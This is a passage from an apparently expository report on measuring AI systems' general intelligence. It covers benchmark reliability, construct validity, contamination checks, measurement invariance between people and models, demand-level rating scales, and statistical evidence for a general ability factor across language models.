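| 100 tasks, one harness | 8 | 12 | 0.44 | 12.4 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one harness | 0.8 | 12 | 0.56 | 9.9 points |
| 100 tasks, each with four harnesses | 8 | 3 | 0.59 | 9.2 points |

The last design needs 400 runs and does better than the one with 1,000. The final column gives the smallest gap between two models' scores that a tester could distinguish from error. It is calculated as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), a formula from *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026).

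*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents. In its main analysis of nine benchmarks, the coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. The harness is part of what is being measured when ranking systems, but it is a source of error when ranking models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the model coefficients by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

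A high coefficient is less useful for a claim about AGI than for ranking systems. The claim depends on whether a system's score reaches a pass mark, and Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they studied. The coefficient also falls when the systems being compared are similar, even if the test is just as precise, and it is hard to estimate from a few systems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated it in several ways for safety tests of five or six models, and the intervals all started at zero and ended between 0.75 and 0.89. The standard error is more informative for judging whether one system reaches a pass mark.

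### Whether errors multiply

Caban argues in an August 2026 paper that problems at different stages of an evaluation compound. Values from 0 to 1 are given for how well the tasks represent the intended ability, how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and how well the grading agrees with an independent standard. The product of these values is meant to be the upper limit for the whole evaluation. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, the limit is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%.

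The evidence that individual stages fail is fairly strong. One study that Caban cites found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 agent benchmarks, including an airline test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Another found that success rates differed by up to nine points depending on which AI model played the customer.

Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Three AI models checked this classification and largely agreed with it (alpha was 0.834). Some of those papers graded with fixed programs, so there was no second grader to compare, though such programs can still be consistently wrong. The broader finding, that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete statistic or none at all, is less certain because the four raters' estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4% and their alpha of 0.549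 was below Caban's own minimum of 0.67. Caban also chose papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the percentages don't describe the field as a whole.

The multiplication has less support. Caban presents it as a heuristic, not a theorem, and couldn't calculate the product for any of the paper's five benchmark setups because none had a usable value for grading. Multiplying also assumes that failures at different stages are independent. Caban warns that biases shared between stages could make the true result worse than the product, but overlapping failures could also make it better. If the simulated users and the graders went wrong only on tasks that were already flawed, 70% of the tasks would be unaffected, not 42%. A more direct check would be to have experts independently assess a sample of the system's work with real users and compare their verdicts with the final scores.

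### The minimum reliability report

An AGI test should publish at least the following for each ability it scores. The numbers of runs, wordings and harnesses are practical minimums, and a system close to the pass mark needs more of each.

| Source of error | Check | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Identify any groups of related questions | Number of questions and groups, score, and 95% interval adjusted for groups |
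| Repeated runs | Run every task at least five times | Average, range, and share of tasks solved every time |
| Wording | Try at least three versions of a sample of questions | Answers gained and lost |
| Harness and tools | Try at least one alternative harness | Full specification and the score with each |
| Graders | Have two people independently mark a sample, including work marked by AI | Kappa or alpha, and each grader's average mark |
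| Faulty questions | Have a qualified person solve each one without seeing the answer | Share corrected or removed, and the score without disputed questions |
| Scoring rule | Choose it before testing | Scores under reasonable alternatives, including other treatments of cheating |
| Versions | Repeat an unchanged set of questions after any update | Exact versions, dates, and change in score |

The human baseline needs its own interval, and the test as a whole needs an estimate of the system's chance of passing it. A system with an independent 95% chance of passing in each of ten required abilities will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Testers can estimate this chance by drawing new samples from the questions and runs they already have, applying the complete pass rule to each sample, and counting how often the system qualifies.

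## Checking that scores measure the intended ability

A system could consistently score 60% on a reasoning test and still get most of that score from something other than reasoning. It might have seen similar questions in training, or the questions might mainly test knowledge.

### From a score to a claim

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Testers therefore have to state the conclusion they want to draw from a score before anyone can check it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line and applies it to AI. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

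| Conclusion from a high GPQA score | What testers still need to show |
|---|---|
| The system can answer more questions of this kind | The questions represent the three sciences fairly, and new ones give similar scores |
| The system can answer scientific questions in general | Scores on GPQA go with results on other measures, such as real graduate exams |
| The system can reason in general | The scores also go with other tests of reasoning, and don't mainly reflect knowledge or memory |

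Experts do better on GPQA than non-experts who can search the web, so the questions evidently require specialised knowledge. But the score alone doesn't show how much reasoning contributed. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that GPQA is useful evidence for the narrow claim and weak evidence for the broad one.

A claim about general reasoning is harder to check because nobody can compare the score with reasoning itself. Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating a theory of the ability and testing the relations it predicts, which they called a nomological network. A theory of learning ability might predict that a system with a high score will need fewer examples to master a new task, improve with practice, and do about as well when the instructions use simpler words.

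No single prediction can establish that a test measures learning, but Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in *The Measurement Revolution* that each additional one narrows the range of plausible measures. They also warn that if the theory is weak, a failed prediction may mean the theory is wrong, rather than the test. This is a serious difficulty for AI because, according to Salaudeen and colleagues, explicit networks for AI abilities don't yet exist.

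By 1995 another psychologist, Samuel Messick, was treating validity as one overall judgement based on several kinds of evidence. Some specialists object, including Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that a test can be valid for a practical purpose even if people disagree about what it measures. If a mathematics score reliably predicts marks in a linear algebra course, a university can use it without settling what mathematical reasoning is. This is a good argument for tests used to select students or coding models, but not for tests of AGI, because saying that a system has general intelligence is a claim about the ability itself.

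### The evidence a score needs

A test should cover the important parts of an ability and as little else as possible. Learning, for example, includes picking up facts by reading, skills by practising, routines by watching others and better methods from criticism. A test of learning made up entirely of unfamiliar games would cover practice but little else, so a high score would support only a claim about learning games. Testers can check coverage by asking outside experts to list the parts of the ability and match each question to one of them. If half the questions match the same part, or some match none, the test needs changing before anyone takes it.

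Testers also need to know how a system arrives at its answers. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) points out that a language model may answer correctly because of sound reasoning, a memorised pattern, a search tool or coincidence. One way to distinguish these is to change a detail that should change the answer. In a well-known test of understanding other people's beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look for it in the basket. If the tester adds that Sally watched the move through a window, she will look in the box. A system that still answers "the basket" has probably recognised the story without working out what Sally knows.

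A model's written reasoning can help too, although it may not describe how the model reached its answer. The reasoning also has to be judged. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines a method in which a second AI model assesses the process on nine dimensions, with six judgements, supporting excerpts and a confidence score for each. The paper rightly treats the judging model as a measuring instrument that needs its own validation, since testers would otherwise be replacing one unchecked score with another.

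Scores should also correlate with other measures as the theory predicts. If a new test measures reasoning, systems that do well on it should do well on reasoning tests in other formats, which psychologists call convergent validity. Its scores should correlate less with measures of other abilities, such as vocabulary, which they call discriminant validity. Discriminant validity is hard to check in AI models because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. A comparison of models from 2023 and 2026 would show a strong correlation between almost any two tests. Testers would learn more by comparing models of similar age and size, or by using factor analysis on many tests.

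A good score on a learning test should predict performance on tasks outside the test, such as learning an unfamiliar accounting program or completing samples of paid work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes what can happen without this check. Legal-research companies advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. When researchers tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both companies' products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

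To show that a benchmark score predicts performance on new tasks, testers need several systems whose scores differ enough to compare. Trying one system on 400 new tasks shows how well it does on them, but not whether systems with higher benchmark scores do better. A saturated benchmark can predict very little because most systems score near the maximum.

The consequences of using a test also matter, especially when they change what a score means. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that a high-risk classification brings many more obligations. If a test of AGI had similar legal effects, a developer might have reason to keep its model's score low, whereas publicity encourages high scores. Either incentive would partly determine the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review under the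 European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including misaligned incentives and gaming.

An accurate score can also lead to a bad decision, such as replacing staff with a system that is good only at multiple-choice questions. Psychologists disagree about whether such misuse makes a test less valid or is only the fault of the people who misused it. The designers of an AGI test could reduce the risk by publishing a list of conclusions that a pass doesn't support.

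### How often benchmark designers supply it

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark designers had done this work. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts read these, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and recorded how the designers had defined the ability, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

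| What the designers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose all their tasks from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Chose some of their tasks this way | A further 27.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
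| Offered evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions that benchmark designers supplied were for concepts with several competing definitions or no clear one, such as "harmlessness". About 61% of the benchmarks measured an ability made up of several others. Bean and colleagues would prefer designers to measure those component abilities separately.

Using tasks that happen to be available can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, for example, is an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on these questions may do worse when the numbers are larger. Answer formats cause a different problem. About a fifth of the benchmarks required some answers in a fixed structure, so a model could find the right answer and still lose marks for formatting. Bean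 and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

The 53.4% figure for validity evidence is probably too high, since some designers only argued that their tasks resembled real work. The percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, as well as everything after 2024, so newer tests may be better or worse. Still, most of these designers were trying to measure something much narrower than general intelligence. An AGI test that combines existing benchmarks will also have their weaknesses.

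### When equal scores mean different things

A test that works well for people may be unsuitable for comparing people with machines. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. If people solve 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while a model solves 40% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, people and the model both average 60%.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Equal numbers of each | Three easy for each hard | Three hard for each easy |
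|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Model | 40% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 70% |

A score of 60% means something different for a person than for the model. A person who gets 60% can almost certainly do the easy tasks, so we can plan on that. The model with the same score fails more than half of the tasks that nearly everyone can do. Changing the mix of questions also changes whether people or the model score higher, even though their abilities stay the same.

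This test lacks measurement invariance, which requires that people and machines of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly. Psychologists usually look for violations by comparing members of two groups who have the same total score and finding questions on which one group does much better. That works when most of the questions are fair and a few are not. In this example, every question favours either people or the model. The scores can't show whether the easy questions are unfair to the model, perhaps because they rely on pictures it can't see well, or whether the hard ones give it an unfair advantage, perhaps because it has seen them before.

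The usual methods also need many test-takers in each group. Independent AI systems are harder to find in large numbers than people, because many models share training data or come from the same family. Reynolds points out that twenty outputs from one model don't count as twenty systems.

Until someone shows invariance, testers should avoid relying on a shared total. They can publish results for each level of difficulty, decide the mix of questions before testing, and set a separate minimum score for tasks that almost everyone can do. The model in the table would then miss the minimum on the easy questions, whatever its average.

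### Do human tests work on language models?

A few studies have checked whether psychological tests work in models as they do in people. Reynolds describes one in which Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral values. Many of the expected relations between scores appeared. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). The scores were also moderately stable when the researchers varied the questions and prompts.

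However, the models' ranking by questionnaire score did not match their ranking by behaviour on related practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. A researcher who checked only the correlations would have thought the questionnaires worked and picked the wrong models as the most prejudiced. Models learn from text in which people express related attitudes together, which could explain why their answers fit the human pattern without predicting how they will act.

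Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a 13-item questionnaire based on a well-established theory of why people adopt technology. It asked how useful and how easy to use Amazon's product recommendations were, and whether the respondent would keep buying from Amazon. The models' answers generally met the standards for convergent, discriminant and predictive validity and agreed with results from people, though LLaMA-2 fell short on convergent validity. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 did better than the older models.

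This result favours using human questionnaires on models, but the method may have helped to produce it. A model tends to give the same answer each time, so Li and colleagues created variety by choosing one question and its answer at random. They then asked the remaining questions one by one, showing the model all the answers so far. Several questions are close in meaning, such as whether recommendations are easy to understand and whether it is easy to understand how to use them. A model that only kept its answers consistent with the earlier ones would give related answers to related questions. That takes some understanding of the questions, but it doesn't show that the model has a lasting attitude to shopping.

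Both studies used questionnaires about attitudes, so they can't settle whether scores on ability tests predict what models do elsewhere. The gap between score and behaviour may be smaller for ability tests, because a model has to solve equations to score well in algebra but can score well on fairness by claiming to be fair. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery would still need a comparison of models' scores with their behaviour in other settings, a check that the questionnaires failed in the study by Jung and colleagues.

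### Contamination

Contamination means that a model has trained on test material, so its score may reflect memorization instead of the intended ability. Bean and colleagues say this is likely even when developers act in good faith, because models train on huge collections of text that can include test questions. A model can gain an advantage without having seen the exact question, since it may have memorized part of the answer or a closely related problem. Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it, by repeatedly choosing whichever methods raise the model's score.

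Testers can detect some contamination with held-out questions, which they write to the same specification as the public ones and keep private. Suppose a model gets 90% on 200 public questions and 72% on 200 held-out ones. The 18-point gap has a 95% interval of about 10 to 26 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the held-out questions might be harder. Testers can check by giving both sets to people who have seen neither, or to a model that finished training before the public questions appeared. If their scores are similar on both sets, contamination becomes the more likely explanation for the first model's gap.

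Bean and colleagues report that models scored significantly lower on a new set of questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They consider contamination the likely reason. They still regard GSM8K as a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school problems, but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

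Testers can alter questions to check whether a model has memorized them. If they change the numbers in a problem so that the answer becomes 57 instead of 42, and the model still answers 42, it has almost certainly remembered the original. Designers can also put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in the test files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on a copy of the files, though one that can't may still have seen the questions elsewhere.

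These methods are better at finding contamination than at ruling it out. A model that has practised on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which is the concern with ARC-AGI, may score equally well on public and held-out questions, leaving no gap to detect. Testers then need new *kinds* of task, and need to say how these differ from anything the model is likely to have practised.

### Rating what each question demands

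Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which gives little idea of how it will do on different questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to solve this with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). The paper has since appeared in *Nature*, according to *ADeLe*, a summary from Microsoft, where some of the researchers work.

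Researchers wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating how much a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. Each scale runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more, with a description and three examples for every level. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other people and 0 for quantitative reasoning. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of the scales, describes how the AI model GPT-4o assigns the ratings.

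Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They tested 15 language models, plotted how each model's success changed as each demand increased, and summarised each model's curves as a profile of 18 abilities. The profiles are based on the demands of the questions, so adding or removing other models doesn't change them.

Comparing a model's profile with a question's demands shows whether the model is likely to succeed and why. In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it scores only 2 on the second ability, for which the question demands 4. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on the demand ratings and the results. It predicted success on individual questions better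 than programs that used the questions' text, and its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen.

The two other sources of difficulty help separate ability from features of the test. *Atypicality* measures how unusual a question is, which matters because a model is more likely to have practised common ones. *Volume* measures how much work a question requires. A system that gets each simple addition right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, although none of them requires more mathematical ability than the others. Another scale, from 0 to 100, measures how hard it is to guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice tests.

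Zhou and colleagues rated existing benchmarks and found that many didn't match their designers' descriptions. Some lacked questions at certain levels of the ability they were supposed to measure, and others depended heavily on other abilities. In the model profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics, learning and, more surprisingly, understanding people.

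ADeLe could help testers compare people and machines. The model that solved 40% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones would do better as difficulty rose, instead of worse. If difficulty followed a single ADeLe scale, that would be a clear sign that one ability score couldn't describe the model. Testers could then look for another demand that explained its failures on the easy questions. They would also have to give people the same questions to check that the demand levels predict human success too.

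Good predictions don't prove that the 18 labels name separate abilities in a machine. Several of the ratings may rise together on hard questions, and a program could use them to predict failure even if some of the labels were wrong. Zhou and colleagues report moderate correlations between the scales, which are consistent with distinct abilities but don't establish them. They also chose different abilities from Hendrycks and colleagues, who give working memory and processing speed a tenth of the total each. Zhou and colleagues consider those two not very informative about AI systems. Since the questions come from existing benchmarks, the results provide less evidence about how systems handle long projects or learn over several weeks.

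### Why sound inferences may not add up

Reynolds argues that we can't infer general ability from a model's high scores on separate tests of mathematics, law, coding and spatial reasoning, even if each test has been carefully validated and supports a sound conclusion about the ability it measures.

His main example is a legal one. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts by an application that searches for its own sources. Together, these results don't show that the reviewed drafts will be reliable. The application could still overlook an important case on 20% of requests, which would be a serious defect. Neither study would detect this, because the question-answering test didn't involve searching and the lawyers were looking only for citations that didn't exist.

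Combining results from different studies can give a wrong estimate even when the studies use the same systems and tasks. Suppose a model with a high benchmark score makes a serious error in 10% of its drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of errors on average across several models. That average may be too high for this model, because a better model's errors can be harder to notice. If reviewers catch only half of its errors, errors remain in 5% of the final documents, not the 1% we would calculate from the average.

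Reynolds proposes checking five things wherever one result is meant to support the next: the system tested, the kinds of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If any of them differ, someone has to supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Even if all five match, testers still have to look for hidden differences, such as a difference in the reviewers' catch rate.

Reynolds accepts that his point fits within existing theory, which already holds that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link. But he argues that his point still adds something, because the weakest-link principle takes for granted that the parts of an argument connect to one another. That is often doubtful in AI research, where developers, academics and customers each study a different version of a product.

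Claims about AGI are especially vulnerable to this problem. Reynolds borrows an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that any set of observations fits more than one generalisation. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before next year and blue otherwise. Likewise, high scores in mathematics, law, coding and spatial reasoning fit the hypothesis that a model has general ability, but also the hypothesis that it does well on short tasks in familiar formats with all the information supplied. A chemistry test of the same kind wouldn't help decide between these hypotheses, but a long task with missing information might.

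The scores in an AGI claim may also come from different setups of one model, such as GPT-6 Astra with and without OpenAI's memory features. The combined results might then not describe any single system, as with switching GPT-5's modes between tests.

Separate tests also don't measure how abilities work together. A system might pass a reasoning test and a memory test, yet fail to use something it learned on Monday to solve a problem on Wednesday. Reynolds allows that narrower findings can support a broader conclusion if researchers test the connections between them. An AGI test would therefore need to include tasks that require several abilities at once. Its designers would need to draw those tasks from a written description of the mental work people do, so that they can't simply choose the combinations a system already handles well.

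## Whether machines have one general ability

The "general" in artificial general intelligence usually means that one system can do many kinds of things. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the g factor, which links people's scores on different mental tests. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, would use AGI in the psychologists' sense, to mean whatever AI systems' scores on different tasks have in common. Under that definition, a group of systems could have a general factor without being very capable. Mice may have a general factor too, according to research cited in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

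Neither broad ability nor a general factor in test scores implies the other. Ten systems could all do the full range of human mental tasks and differ only in small, unrelated strengths. A good score on one test then wouldn't predict a good score on the next, so there would be no general factor. Ten other systems could be limited to answering short written questions, with the better systems better at every subject. Their scores would have a strong general factor, although none of them could recognise a face or remember yesterday's conversation.

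### How to calculate a general factor

The simplest method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. Suppose there are ten tests, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.5. The total variance is 10. Because all the correlations are equal, the best sum weights the tests equally. Its variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, where the 1 comes from each test's own variance and the 9 × 0.5 from its correlations with the other nine. The first principal component therefore accounts for 55% of the total variance, and the other nine account for 5% each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 10%.

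If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first principal component explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. A correlation of 0.5 gives 55% with ten tests and 60% with five, so a short battery can make a general factor look stronger. Factor analysis, which models only the variation that tests share, would give 50% in both cases. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

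### What studies of language models found

Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied factor analysis to AI in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. For the version published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024, they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so they removed some with a clustering program, then dropped models that had a similar name to another model and the same number of parameters (adjustable weights). This left 591 models.

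The 12 tests covered reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. All of them correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

The choice of tests explains part of this. The three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test. None of the 12 tests measured vision, short-term memory or speed. Many were also very long, which makes scores more repeatable and raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

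Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as CHC theory suggests, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. They adjusted their final statistical model after seeing the data, so it needs checking on other language models.

Several later analyses also found one dominant dimension. They include *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

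| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (factor) |
| Jin and colleagues | 4,576 | 6 | 76% (component) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor) |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% (component) |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% (component) |

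An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors rather than one in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. But 29 models is a small sample for separating factors among so many tasks. Ryan Burnell later led the work on DeepMind's ten faculties.

A strong factor may also reflect the tests more than the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% as a sign that popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic mental skills. Epoch AI used a more varied set of benchmarks and found a weaker first component and a possible second one, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on this second component are good at operating computers but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Anthropic's Claude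 models. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding and computer use.

David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm the change.

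Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialised abilities hidden by the general factor. But the subtraction itself makes correlations negative, because a model that beats its overall level on one test has to fall below it on others. With five tests, we would expect an average of about −0.25 even without real trade-offs. More interestingly, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with coding, both at 0.5 or more.

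### How Epoch's index puts models on one scale

If one dimension explains most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all of them, and old benchmarks are too easy for new models. Epoch therefore estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have been tested on several of them. A school could compare pupils who sat different exams in the same way, if enough other pupils had sat both.

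Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its index value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index value of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

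Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores, not the models' release dates or training compute. It sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its position on the scale.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound, because although ten points always multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers on ARC-AGI by about eight under Epoch's formula, a formula with a differently shaped curve could put the models in the same order but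 space them differently.

The formula also assigns each model only one capability value, so the index can't by itself show that models have a single general ability. Evidence for that has to come from how well the formula fits benchmark scores. Epoch AI reports that index values predict scores on individual benchmarks very well, but the fit is worse for specialised models, which can get a low value despite being excellent in their own field. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models are in the ranking, funded and took part in the research behind the index.

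### Models as relatives

Statistical studies of people usually treat each person as a separate case, but many language models are variants of a few base models that other developers have trained further. Suppose 100 variants of one base model average 30% on each of two tests, and 100 variants of a better base model average 70%. Within each family, scores on each test have a standard deviation of five points, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all 200 models, the two tests correlate at 0.94. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two base models, so the 200 models should not be counted as 200 separate cases.

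Filtering by name, as Ilić and Gignac did, removes obvious copies but not all relatives, since two variants of one base model can have quite different names. Jin and colleagues separately analysed the variants of eight common base models. For five, the three main dimensions of the scores were nearly the same, but Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B had different patterns. A factor calculated from all the models together may therefore describe some families poorly.

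Choosing only one model per family wouldn't make the models in the sample fully independent either. Krakauer points out that different companies train on overlapping text, build each model to improve on earlier ones, and try to do well on the same benchmarks.

### Training compute as a common cause

Models trained with more computing power tend to do better at nearly everything, which could make unrelated abilities look related. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other, and each also correlates at 0.8 with training compute. To find the correlation among models with equal compute, we subtract the part that compute explains and rescale the rest:

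(0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.16 / 0.36 = 0.44

Nearly half of the original correlation disappears. With ten such tests, the first component's share would fall from 82% to 50%.

Scale and general progress appear to explain some, but not all, of the general factor in real data. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and that the gains were largest below about 10 billion parameters. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, which partly reflects compute, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

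Even if compute explained the whole correlation, we still wouldn't know whether models have one general ability. Extra compute might improve a single ability that helps with every test, or many separate abilities at once. Holding compute constant would reduce the correlation in both cases. Epoch AI draws a similar distinction between a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, where developers improve each ability separately and the scores rise together because customers want all of them.

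Training a model in one ability and checking what else improves can provide evidence that correlations can't. Jin and colleagues trained four base models to follow instructions and then tested them on difficult mathematics. The score rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29% to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B and fell from 13% to 12% for Gemma-2-9B. They propose that general ability improves instruction-following, which then improves mathematics. Their experiment supports the second step for the Qwen models but gives little support for it in the other two.

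### What a factor does not explain

A general factor describes how systems differ from one another, but it doesn't show that any of them contains a single mechanism for general intelligence. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether the factor reflects such a mechanism in people. Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor in 1904, thought of it as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the factor could arise without any such energy.

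A simple version of Thomson's argument starts with 1,000 small, unrelated skills. Each test uses 500 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests share about 250 skills, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce the 55% component calculated earlier, even though nobody in the example has a general ability.

Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every system has or that every system lacks. If all the models score zero on a test, there are no differences to correlate with scores on other tests, and the test drops out of the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues. A study of similar models could therefore find a strong general factor but miss one of their most serious weaknesses.

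### Intelligence or trained achievement

Gignac and Szodorai raise a different doubt about what the factor represents. They define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to complete novel tasks, under standard conditions and with objectively correct answers. Ideally, the test-taker doesn't know what type of question to expect. They classify success on practised tasks as achievement or expertise, a distinction similar to Chollet's between intelligence and skill. They conclude that the current evidence for artificial achievement and expertise is stronger than the evidence for artificial intelligence.

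Broad training could produce a general factor, just as a good school can improve pupils' marks in every subject, so finding one doesn't settle whether machines have general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac therefore call the factor they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a test that could help show whether machines have one general ability in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests. At the first level, developers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests, as IBM had done for the quiz. At the second level, the computer would have to use the algorithms it already had and organise the information by itself. Only success at the second level would count as intelligence.

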